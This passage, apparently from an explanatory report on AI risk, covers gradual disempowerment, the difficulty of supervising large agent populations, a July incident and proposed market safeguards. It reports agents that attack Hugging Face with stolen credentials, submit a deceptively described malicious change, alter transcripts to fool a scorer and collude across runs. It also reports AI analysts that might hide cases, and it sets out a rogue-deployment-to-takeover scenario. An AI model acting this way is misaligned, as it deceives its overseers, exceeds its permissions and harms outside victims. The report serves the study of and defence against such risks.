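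In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its agents not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have the same options as the first's, plus some illegal ones, so they will sometimes do better. An agent could also spread by appearing more useful than it is, or by becoming so entangled in a company's daily work that nobody wants to switch it off.

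Having more options isn't always an advantage, however. A company that is liable for its agent's crimes might pay extra for one that reliably obeys the law. Hendrycks's historical evidence is also limited. Developers moved from programs with rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand. This shift shows that competition can make developers give up a safety property, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

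In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that people direct most of the selection. Boudry argues in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that the domestication of animals is a better comparison. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave unequal numbers of offspring, but people made them friendly and obedient by choosing which ones bred. Developers and buyers could do the same with AI, even in a very competitive market. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that go "feral", competing and reproducing without people choosing among them.

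This is a strong objection to the idea that selection must produce selfish agents. But buyers select for what benefits them, which could include pricing agents that collude, just as people have bred dogs to fight as well as to be friendly. Buyers also can't select for behaviour they don't notice. Lo and Zhao point out that telling helpful agents from selfish ones takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit when helpful agents become more common. Each buyer therefore has a reason to leave the checking to others.

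### Companies that stop needing people

Selection can also act on companies. Critch (2021) tells a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* in which software learns to do managers' jobs. Companies that use it make decisions faster, so their competitors have to adopt it too. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until together they can operate without any human-run company. Critch calls this network a "production web".

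At first, people enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then changes the details, so that in one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more continues no matter who takes each step. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since different people take the lead at different times and anyone who wanders off catches up. If the production web is similar, people would have to reduce the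 competitive pressure to stop it, because shutting down one company or realigning one AI system wouldn't be enough.

Critics ask why a company whose AI manager was aligned with its shareholders would ever stop serving them. Such a manager could reinvest profits for as long as this benefited the owners, pay them later, and warn the board of a coming disaster. Critch answers that the board will already have told the manager to stop consulting it, because meetings slow the company down. Boards face the same prisoner's dilemma as the agents in the database example. Every board might prefer that all companies kept these meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would fall behind its competitors.

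How plausible this story is depends on how much human involvement holds companies back. Suppose one company earns 10% a year and reinvests everything, while another earns the same return but spends 1% of its profits on supporting people and reinvests the rest. After a century, the first company is only about 10% larger. Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but expects companies that ignore human values to pull ahead early on. The story is most plausible where keeping people involved puts a company at a large disadvantage, for example if a deal that AI systems could close in a second has to wait a day for a signature.

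### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this concern from companies to society as a whole. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Unlike a sudden takeover, it could happen without any AI system seeking power, and even if every system followed its instructions correctly.

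The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. It then runs as follows:

1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work. Companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.
2. Institutions come to depend less on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. People lose the leverage that this dependence gave them. A strike achieves little if the employer can run without the strikers.
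4. Institutions drift away from what people want, and people can no longer correct them, even if they keep the right to vote and own property.

About 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Companies produce mostly what people want because people earn the money that buys it. If AI did the work, that money would no longer go mainly to workers, and AI-run businesses might become each other's most important customers.

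States have also needed their citizens. Governments that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and one that taxed mainly AI companies might be in a similar position. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, but AI systems could take over their jobs.

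Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural ideas to organisms that need human hosts. An ideology that ruined its followers used to limit its own spread, because it ran out of followers. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation without human believers. A minor early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, the text entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave the same way.

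Influence over one of the three systems can weaken people's hold on the others, so the systems may not keep each other in check. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion, and friendlier laws then increase its profits. A remedy in one system can also weaken people's position in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens then rely on the state for their living at a time when it no longer depends on them. Similarly, a law against manipulative AI content would protect culture by giving the state more power over what people can say.

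In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

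### Ownership, AI delegates and resistance

Property is the most obvious protection for human influence, but it may not be enough. People who own AI companies could live on the profits and still decide how to spend them. However, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, yet lost power to entrepreneurs.

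Suppose landowners hold 90% of a country's wealth and industrialists hold the rest. If the landowners' wealth grows by 2% a year and the industrialists' by 5%, then after 76 years the landowners hold less than half, although they are about 4.5 times as rich as before. They fall behind only if they keep their money in land. Similarly, people could keep up with AI companies by buying shares in them, but most people own very little. Ownership is also worth something only while a government enforces it, and a government that didn't need its citizens would have less reason to enforce their property rights.

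People could also use aligned AI to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent a person faithfully and keep pace with automated competitors. A delegate could, for example, read a thousand-page bill overnight and object to the parts that would hurt the person it represents. But a delegate still needs something to offer in negotiations, and it can't restore the value of that person's labour. Delegates would probably be most useful early on, while people still had leverage to exchange for lasting rights. Even then, people would face the commitment problem that Powell describes in wars, since a side that expects to become much stronger may not keep its promises.

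The remaining hope is that people would notice the drift and stop it together. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but none that slows it. People interpret new technology, argue about it and organise against it. They may also react to what they expect AI to do, long before it happens. Jedlička therefore thinks a smooth decline without major social conflict is unlikely.

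Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing to incentives. Limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and the more is given up, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

The strength of this reply depends on how much growth a country would give up. Suppose two economies are the same size and the first limits its use of AI. If the second grows 1% faster each year, it takes about 70 years to become twice as large as the first, which leaves decades for negotiation. With a 10% advantage, it takes just over seven years. Jedlička's objection makes a quiet, uninterrupted decline less likely, but resistance could also fail, or lead to a violent and very harmful conflict.

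### Attempts to measure influence

Economists already track labour's share of output. Kulveit and colleagues propose also tracking AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) proposes a single number for human economic power, the share of all labour income that goes to people:

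*P* = *w*<sub>h</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub> / (*w*<sub>h</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub> + *w*<sub>a</sub>*L*<sub>a</sub>),

where *w* is the wage and *L* the amount of labour, for humans (h) and AI (a). If people earn $60 billion and AI labour earns $20 billion, *P* is 75%. If AI's earnings grow to $540 billion while people's stay the same, *P* falls to 10%. In the paper's model people's wages also fall as AI labour grows, which lowers *P* further.

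This number doesn't account for who owns the AI systems. An AI's "wages" go to whoever controls it, so *P* could approach zero because a few people had become extremely powerful. That would be a serious problem, but a different one from humanity as a whole losing control, and taxing those owners would do more to solve it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations between individual users and AI assistants for signs that the users might form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically theirs, or act against their values. It didn't count taking an assistant's advice as a problem by itself. The potential for these outcomes rose over time, though the cause is uncertain. This relates to gradual disempowerment because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' decisions reflected human values less well.

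*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models a similar loop for one person, in which an AI adviser's advice can change how much the person relies on it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by the variety of goals they can achieve, and proposes that AI systems try to increase it for everyone. But the paper doesn't investigate people's power over what others can achieve, which is central to politics. So far, we can't use these measures to determine whether societies are moving towards the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

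### Full replacement and self-chosen successors

Gradual disempowerment depends on how completely AI can replace people, and it doesn't require superintelligence. Suppose a product requires 100 tasks, each of which takes a person an hour. If AI does 99 of them, the workers who do the last one can still halt production, and an hour of their labour supports 100 times as much output as before, so their wages might rise. Once AI can do the last task too, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the AI costs.

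Wages may therefore be a poor early warning. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path, inspired by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's economic simulations, in which wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Current measurements are little help in estimating how close that point is, because METR's 27-hour time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, while many jobs also involve physical work, trust or legal responsibility.

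People could lose some kinds of leverage much earlier than others. A government that replaced its soldiers and police with AI would remove an important check on its power, even if it still needed human nurses and teachers.

Lo and Zhao identify another threshold, the ability of AI systems to recover from failures without human help. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all. If people preferentially repair systems that have been helpful, helping people insures a system against such faults. Suppose these faults occur in 2% of generations, helping reduces growth by 5%, and only people can make repairs, which they do only for helpful agents. The fastest-growing type of agent then helps 40% of the time (0.02/0.05).

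This incentive weakens as the agents learn to repair themselves, and in the same example it disappears once their own repair capacity reaches about 41% of what people provide. Nobody has measured these quantities for real systems, and the model assumes that agents don't plan ahead. But the model shows why AI systems that depend on people only somewhat may not stay helpful.

The comparison with dog breeding would be weaker if agents chose or trained their successors, because people would no longer be the breeders. Hendrycks expects people to lose influence over the aims of each new generation if AI systems run the projects that develop it. Generations could also become much shorter. Unrestrained agents needed 24 rounds to become a majority, which would take 24 years at one round a year but less than a month at one round a day.

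*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, compares three ways AI systems could evolve. In Darwinian evolution, successful variants leave more copies. In Lamarckian evolution, a system also passes on improvements it learned during its life. An agent might do this by adding its best solutions to its successor's training data. In agent-directed evolution, the agents themselves direct the changes.

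Agent-directed evolution need not favour selfishness, because agents that shared their developers' aims could notice that competition was rewarding bad behaviour and refuse to pass it on. But small errors could build up. If each generation kept 99% of the previous one's commitment to human interests and nobody corrected the loss, only about 61% would remain after 50 generations. People would have to detect a change of 1% per generation, probably with help from the same AI systems whose aims were changing.

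## Human supervision of large populations and sudden loss of control

People might lose influence gradually over decades, but they can also lose track of a population of agents within days. OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. *Loss of control* usually means something worse: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The July incident didn't go that far, because the agents' runs ended and OpenAI later deactivated the internal model that most of them ran on.

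### What a supervisor needs

Under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, a person in charge of AI agents must be able to set and later change the agents' goals, observe what the agents do, correct them, and stop them.

Chin and colleagues describe observing and correcting as a loop. The supervisor senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then checks what changed. If any part of the loop fails, control fails. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff had found the agents' notes to one another but decided that the test could continue.

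A complete loop can also be too weak or too slow. A thermostat can't keep a room warm in a blizzard if the heater is too small, or in any weather if it measures the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A powerful heater set never to run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a small one. Similarly, a manager may have the authority to shut agents down but never be willing to use it.

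W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, expressed this idea in 1956 as the *law of requisite variety*. A controller needs enough different responses to match the different things that can go wrong. Suppose a group of agents can get into 12 kinds of trouble, and the same response would lead to a different result in each. An operator with four responses can't reduce the number of possible results to fewer than three (12/4). Getting the same good result every time would take 12 responses.

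When agents interact, the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents. If each agent is either working normally, stuck or breaking rules, two agents have nine possible combinations and ten agents have 59,049. Many combinations call for the same response, but no operator can plan for each one separately.

One solution is to give the agents fewer options. Chin and colleagues point out that a delivery company sets its drivers' routes and pays bonuses for meeting targets instead of steering them from minute to minute. But limiting agents' options also makes them less able to deal with surprises, and so somewhat less useful.

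Another solution is a response that gives the same result whatever has gone wrong, such as switching everything off. This makes a reliable way to stop agents very valuable, because an operator can use it without understanding what a thousand agents are doing.

### Reading what the agents write

During the July incident, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board in about five days. A person reading one a minute would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work. Keeping up with the agents would take about ten people reading at all times, so the company would have to employ about 40 readers on 40-hour weeks for this one board.

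The Navier–Stokes group sent 2.7 million messages. At one message a minute, one person would need 45,000 hours to read them, or 25 years at 1,800 working hours a year.

Supervisors can read a random sample instead. If they read 1% of messages and a project leaves 100 messages that would each reveal it, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99^100). With 1,000 such messages, they would almost certainly see one. Sampling can detect a large, open project such as the attack on Hugging Face, which at its height accounted for about 60% of the board's traffic. But a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any particular message, such as the one in which an agent posted working login credentials.

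Readers also have to understand what they read. Agents on the board wrote in dense abbreviations, and Wijk and colleagues mistook the name of one of the most important agents for a project phase. They discovered the mistake only on their third visit to OpenAI.

### Three people, six days and $400,000

Wijk and colleagues' investigation gives some idea of how much work it takes to understand a population after the fact. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. If they had done nothing but read messages for eight hours a day, they would have read about 12% of the board.

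They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. Even at a million tokens each (roughly 750,000 words), one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 36 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often managed further agents. This used about $400,000 of API credits (payment for running a model on a developer's servers), or more than $300 for each agent on the board. OpenAI provided the credits for free. At the same rate, investigating 100,000 agents would cost about $33 million, although cheaper models could reduce this.

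The investigators say these AI analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. Their writing was often hard to follow, and they didn't always emphasise the most important findings.

They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst may have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

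The data limited what the investigators could learn. The transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and agents had altered entries in at least 96 of them. The investigators also couldn't question the internal model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI. They also knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when, and nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. Someone supervising agents in real time would lack these advantages.

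### Handing supervision to AI

AI developers already supervise their agents in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff found only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

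People couldn't have done this themselves, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 850 people working full time for a year. But the people in charge now have to decide whether to believe Claude's answer.

People can check an AI supervisor's alarms fairly easily by looking at the actions it flags, but it is much harder to check its assurances that nothing is wrong. To be 95% confident that a supervisor has missed a serious case in fewer than one in 10,000 of the transcripts it cleared, people would have to read about 30,000 of them at random and find no serious cases. That would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Even then, 9.2 million transcripts could contain as many as 920 missed cases.

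Random checks also rely on the supervisor making only honest mistakes. A supervisor that wanted to protect other agents could report everything accurately except the few cases that mattered most. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from their AI analysts but weren't confident they would have detected them. They had particular reason to worry because some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analysts. Adding a second AI supervisor helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first.

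When AI supervises the agents, people no longer need to watch thousands of them, but they need to know whether a smaller number of AI supervisors are competent and honest. This can still be worthwhile, because people can test a few supervisors much more thoroughly than a whole population. But a single bad supervisor can hide many bad agents, and one with the power to approve or stop their work would be a valuable ally for them.

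In a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety tests, so people may struggle to verify the oversight system. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the section on risks from misaligned models, including Claude. People at Anthropic and METR also assessed those risks, but they relied partly on evidence from AI monitors.

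### Why a population is harder to stop

An operator can stop one agent by ending its run. A population is harder to stop because it has many copies, keeps records that outlast any single copy, and may do work that people can't easily give up.

Suppose 10,000 copies are running and a stop command works on each with 99.9% reliability, independently of the others. About ten copies will probably keep running, and the chance of stopping them all is about one in 22,000. If each copy still running could start another every day, ten would become more than 10,000 in ten days. Cutting the power avoids this problem while all the copies run on computers the operator controls, but not once some are running somewhere the operator doesn't know about.

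Shared records allow new agents to continue where others stopped. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the July agents' runs had ended, so ending runs helps. But agents on a different model later continued from what was left on the message board. Erasing records isn't enough either, since agents had started that board soon after engineers accidentally wiped the earlier notes.

To stop such a group permanently, an operator has to deal with the running copies, the records, the access they gained, and whatever led them to organise. OpenAI also removed the internal model from use, which was more thorough but meant that researchers could no longer experiment on it to find out why it had behaved as it did.

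The more a company depends on its agents, the more it costs to stop them. Suppose a company's agents do work worth $1 million a day, and letting compromised agents run for another day would cause $100 million of damage. Stopping them for a day is worthwhile if the company thinks there is more than a 1% chance that they are compromised. If the agents' work becomes worth $10 million a day, the company needs to be more than 10% sure. It would therefore ignore some warnings that it once would have acted on, even though the potential damage is the same.

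The consequences may be worse still if staff have forgotten how to do the work or have left. AI companies are also becoming more dependent on their own agents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list of concerns about Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

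### From a rogue deployment to a takeover

A *rogue deployment* is a set of AI agents running on an organisation's computers outside its knowledge or control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July incident, has described how a rogue deployment could lead to a wider takeover. Writing in a personal capacity in August 2026, Cotra judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full takeover.

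The table gives the steps in Cotra's scenario, along with a central assumption and an objection for each.

| Step | Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company | They want something that outlasts their current tasks | The July agents mostly wanted to pass a test |
| They interfere with the systems that should detect them | They can do so without raising an alarm | Separate monitors, outside victims or computing bills could reveal them |
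| They bring in newer, more capable models | The newer models adopt the group's aims | A model with different training might refuse or report them |
| The company hands over its operations and AI development, so the group comes to control both | People keep trusting the agents and supplying computers | Visible failures could lead people to take work back |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the group seizes power | The compromised systems reach the institutions that hold physical force | States can use several suppliers and keep people in command |

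Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Cotra gave no such deadline for the later steps, although some readers took the forecast as a prediction of a takeover within six months.

There is some independent evidence about the first step. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of METR's findings in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), agents at that time could plausibly have set up a basic rogue deployment, and might have had a reason to, but couldn't have made it very robust. In July, agents kept a hidden project going for days and across many separate runs.

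Cotra's argument is weaker on motive. An agent that wants a high score has little reason to maintain a secret base after its task ends. Some July agents risked their own scores to help the others, which Cotra can cite as a sign that their aims already went beyond their individual tasks, but that project was also about passing the test. For Cotra's scenario to occur, agents would have to start trying to keep the group in existence and hide it from people. The July agents altered records mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and Cotra concedes that they weren't trying very hard to avoid human notice.

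Better security might also prevent the first step. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Several readers asked Cotra why OpenAI hadn't tested its agents on computers with no outside connections. Such isolation would make accidental contact much less likely, but companies also want agents to do ordinary work that needs shared files, software and internet access.

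A small rogue deployment could be hard to detect inside a very large company. If a developer runs a million agents, 1,000 rogue ones add only 0.1% to the computing bill, which normal variation could conceal. But a group that small might find it hard to achieve much, and if it grew to be more useful to its members, it would be easier to notice.

The evidence for the third step is mixed. In July, agents running on a second internal model built on what earlier agents had left behind, so one model can continue another's project. But both models came from the same developer, and they cooperated on breaking into a system rather than on a lasting plan to control the company. Cotra suggests that a rogue group could try to shape the next model's aims. This would be easier if AI agents did most of the training, so the handover of AI development is the most important step after the first. A company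 that kept people in charge of training could still lose control of some computers, but the group would have much more difficulty passing on its aims.

The last step depends heavily on decisions outside the AI company. An agent group that controls a developer's research still can't command an army unless the army relies on the developer's systems. The group could try to gain influence through products, money or persuasion, but each would give people more chances to notice.

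The overall probability depends heavily on how strong these objections are. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 3% chance. At 90% per step, it would have a 59% chance. Twenty independent attempts with a 3% chance each would have about a 46% chance of at least one success. But real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a failure that people noticed would probably lead them to improve security, while one they missed could teach the next group what to avoid.

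### A judgement of low risk

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, up from very low in an earlier report. It argued that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if misalignment did occur.

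In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

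This was a fairly brief review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither.

A risk that is low only because a model lacks the capability to cause harm may not stay low, since capability is the factor most likely to change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail. The overall risk is one in 2,000. If the model's successor has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to one in 40, even though dangerous aims are no more likely and the safeguards are just as good. To bring the risk back to one in 2,000, improvements in alignment and safeguards would together have to reduce it by a factor of 50. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

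An argument from limited capability also needs a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to find one for Claude Mythos 5 before its release by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit from these tests alone. Partly from other evidence, METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

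Later models are likely to come quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) points out that Amodei had meanwhile called for slower progress in capabilities. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

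METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, AI speeding up AI research too much. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The time between a warning and the danger shrinks as progress speeds up. If a safeguard takes a year to build, and models would have become dangerous in 18 months at the old pace, the developer has six months to spare. At twice the pace, they become dangerous after nine months, three months before the safeguard is ready.

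This calculation assumes steady progress. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own assessment is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If they do, tests of one generation could give little warning about the next.

### Why experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues describe expert views on loss of control that range from finding it implausible to expecting it. Joe Benton is at the more worried end. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that people may share the world with agents smarter than any human within a couple of years, and may be unable to constrain what those agents can do.

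Part of the disagreement is about future progress. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Someone who expects a slowdown can agree with METR about today's models and conclude that developers have time to improve their safeguards. Benton expects developers to use AI to improve AI, so he takes little reassurance from METR's judgement about today's models.

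Experts also define loss of control differently, so two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether it has already occurred. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents in July by this definition, but it did not by the stricter definition, which requires the loss to be nearly or completely irreversible.

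Uuk and colleagues also identified eight properties that could help an AI system escape control and reviewed the quality of the evidence on them. Three reviewers judged whether each of 19 studies measured what it was designed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would apply outside the laboratory.

The evidence for loss of control was rated "weakly plausible" overall, as was the evidence for most of the individual properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and persuasion. Evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves and survive independently was rated only "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted. The evidence leaned against situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in), partly because this knowledge is hard to distinguish from memorised text in tests.

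These ratings measure how good the evidence is, not how high the probability is. No study scored highly for how well its results would carry over to real use. The review covered models only up to mid-2025 and left out gradual disempowerment and other cases in which people hand over control themselves. It therefore doesn't conflict with METR's more recent concerns about capable agents inside AI companies.

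The July incident helps address one weakness that Uuk and colleagues identified, because the agents attacked a real company. The incident is good evidence that agents can evade restrictions together, but much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting power. Sceptics can reasonably say that the most dangerous motive in Cotra's scenario has so far appeared only in speculation and staged tests.

Better evidence about that motive may be hard to get. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers can't responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. For example, letting an agent try to spread across the open internet would show whether it could, but might cause the harm the test was meant to help prevent. Real incidents may not provide the evidence either, because people couldn't study a group that successfully hid from them.

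Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to undo, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". It is especially severe for loss of control, because the clearest evidence would be a case that people couldn't reverse.

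## Safeguards for whole populations of agents

An operator who can't read millions of messages can still decide which agents may interact, what each may do, and how fast it may act. Companies already use some of these safeguards on their own agents, but most are still only proposals when the agents belong to many different owners.

### A market with a boundary

In the most detailed proposal, agents would trade inside a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets partly separated from the ordinary economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sorts such economies by whether people design them or they grow by themselves, and by how permeable their boundaries are, meaning how much events on one side can affect the other. If nobody designs the economy and its boundary is fully open, agents take part in the human economy. The researchers think current trends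 lead roughly there.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden market collapse. A similar crash among agents could spread to people's savings if money could move freely between the agents' market and the ordinary economy. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents couldn't buy anything that people need. As a compromise, agents could use their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money. If the exchange converted at most $1 million a day, runaway trading couldn't drain more than that from ordinary bank accounts in the first day, while people investigated.

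In their December paper, Tomašev and colleagues turn this idea into four layers of protection: the market's rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They don't expect any single measure to be enough, and they rely on the layers failing in different ways. If each layer independently misses 10% of harmful actions, one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if all four rely on the same AI model, and that model mistakes 2% of harmful actions for safe ones, at least 2% get through, which is at least 200 times as many.

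### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a bakery chain's agent pays another company's agent $200 to forecast demand for bread, then orders $20,000 of flour based on the forecast. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. Before either agent can enter, the market checks its digital identity, its legal owner, and certificates showing that it meets safety standards. This keeps out agents that nobody answers for.
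2. The forecaster has registered as a data analyst. The market's software therefore lets it read the bakery's sales records, but not its payroll, and doesn't let it place orders.
3. A program holds the terms of the contract, including a limit on computing. Because the sales records are confidential, the forecaster also deposits a stake, which it will lose if it misuses them.
4. The forecaster gets outside data, such as weather reports, through a gateway that screens out text planted to hijack agents. If it suddenly makes thousands of requests, automatic limits slow it down.
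5. A simple program can check that the forecast covers every shop, but not whether it is any good. An AI judge supplied by an independent body decides that, and the program then pays the forecaster or withholds the money.
6. A person approves the flour order, since it affects the world outside the market. This should catch an order for a hundred times too much flour.
7. If something still goes wrong, investigators can use tamper-proof records to trace the order back to the decision that caused it. Monitoring software also searches for suspicious patterns across many purchases, such as rival forecasters that all charge the same high price.

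These steps would catch crude fraud and many mistakes. They might not catch a forecast set 5% too high because the forecasting agent's owner also sells flour. The agent has a valid identity and stays within its role, the forecast looks plausible to the judge, and the order looks ordinary to the manager. Someone would have to compare many forecasts with actual sales to notice the bias.

Human approval also becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of purchases grows. A manager can examine each of ten orders a day, but has less than 30 seconds for each when there are 1,000. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions.

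The stake has a similar problem. Suppose the forecaster could make $1,000 by secretly selling the bakery's records. If the market would catch half of such sales, the stake has to be more than $2,000 to make selling unprofitable. If better agents hid their sales so well that the market caught only 5%, the stake would have to exceed $20,000. If the market also wrongly took the stakes of 1% of honest forecasters, a $20,000 stake would cost an honest forecaster an average of $200 per job, which is its whole fee. As in Lo and Zhao's model, harsher penalties can't make up for poor detection without driving out honest agents.

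### Fees and limits

Fees can correct incentives that greater skill leaves unchanged. On the crowded server from the experiments on teams, four agents each ran 24 jobs when 15 would have been best for everyone. When each is running 15, one extra job takes $1 off the value of each of the 45 jobs the other three are running. If the operator charges a fee of $45 per job to match this loss, each agent does best by running exactly 15. The operator can then divide each agent's fees among the other three, so that each ends up with $900 instead of $576.

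Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, and even a rough one helps. With a fee of only $20, each agent would run 20 jobs and each user would end up with $800. More capable agents would respond to the fee at least as well as weaker ones. But someone must be able to measure the damage and collect the money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee for cluttering a shared database. The fee would rise with the share of an agent's text that repeats existing entries. They concede that repetition is sometimes useful, so the right fee would depend on the task.

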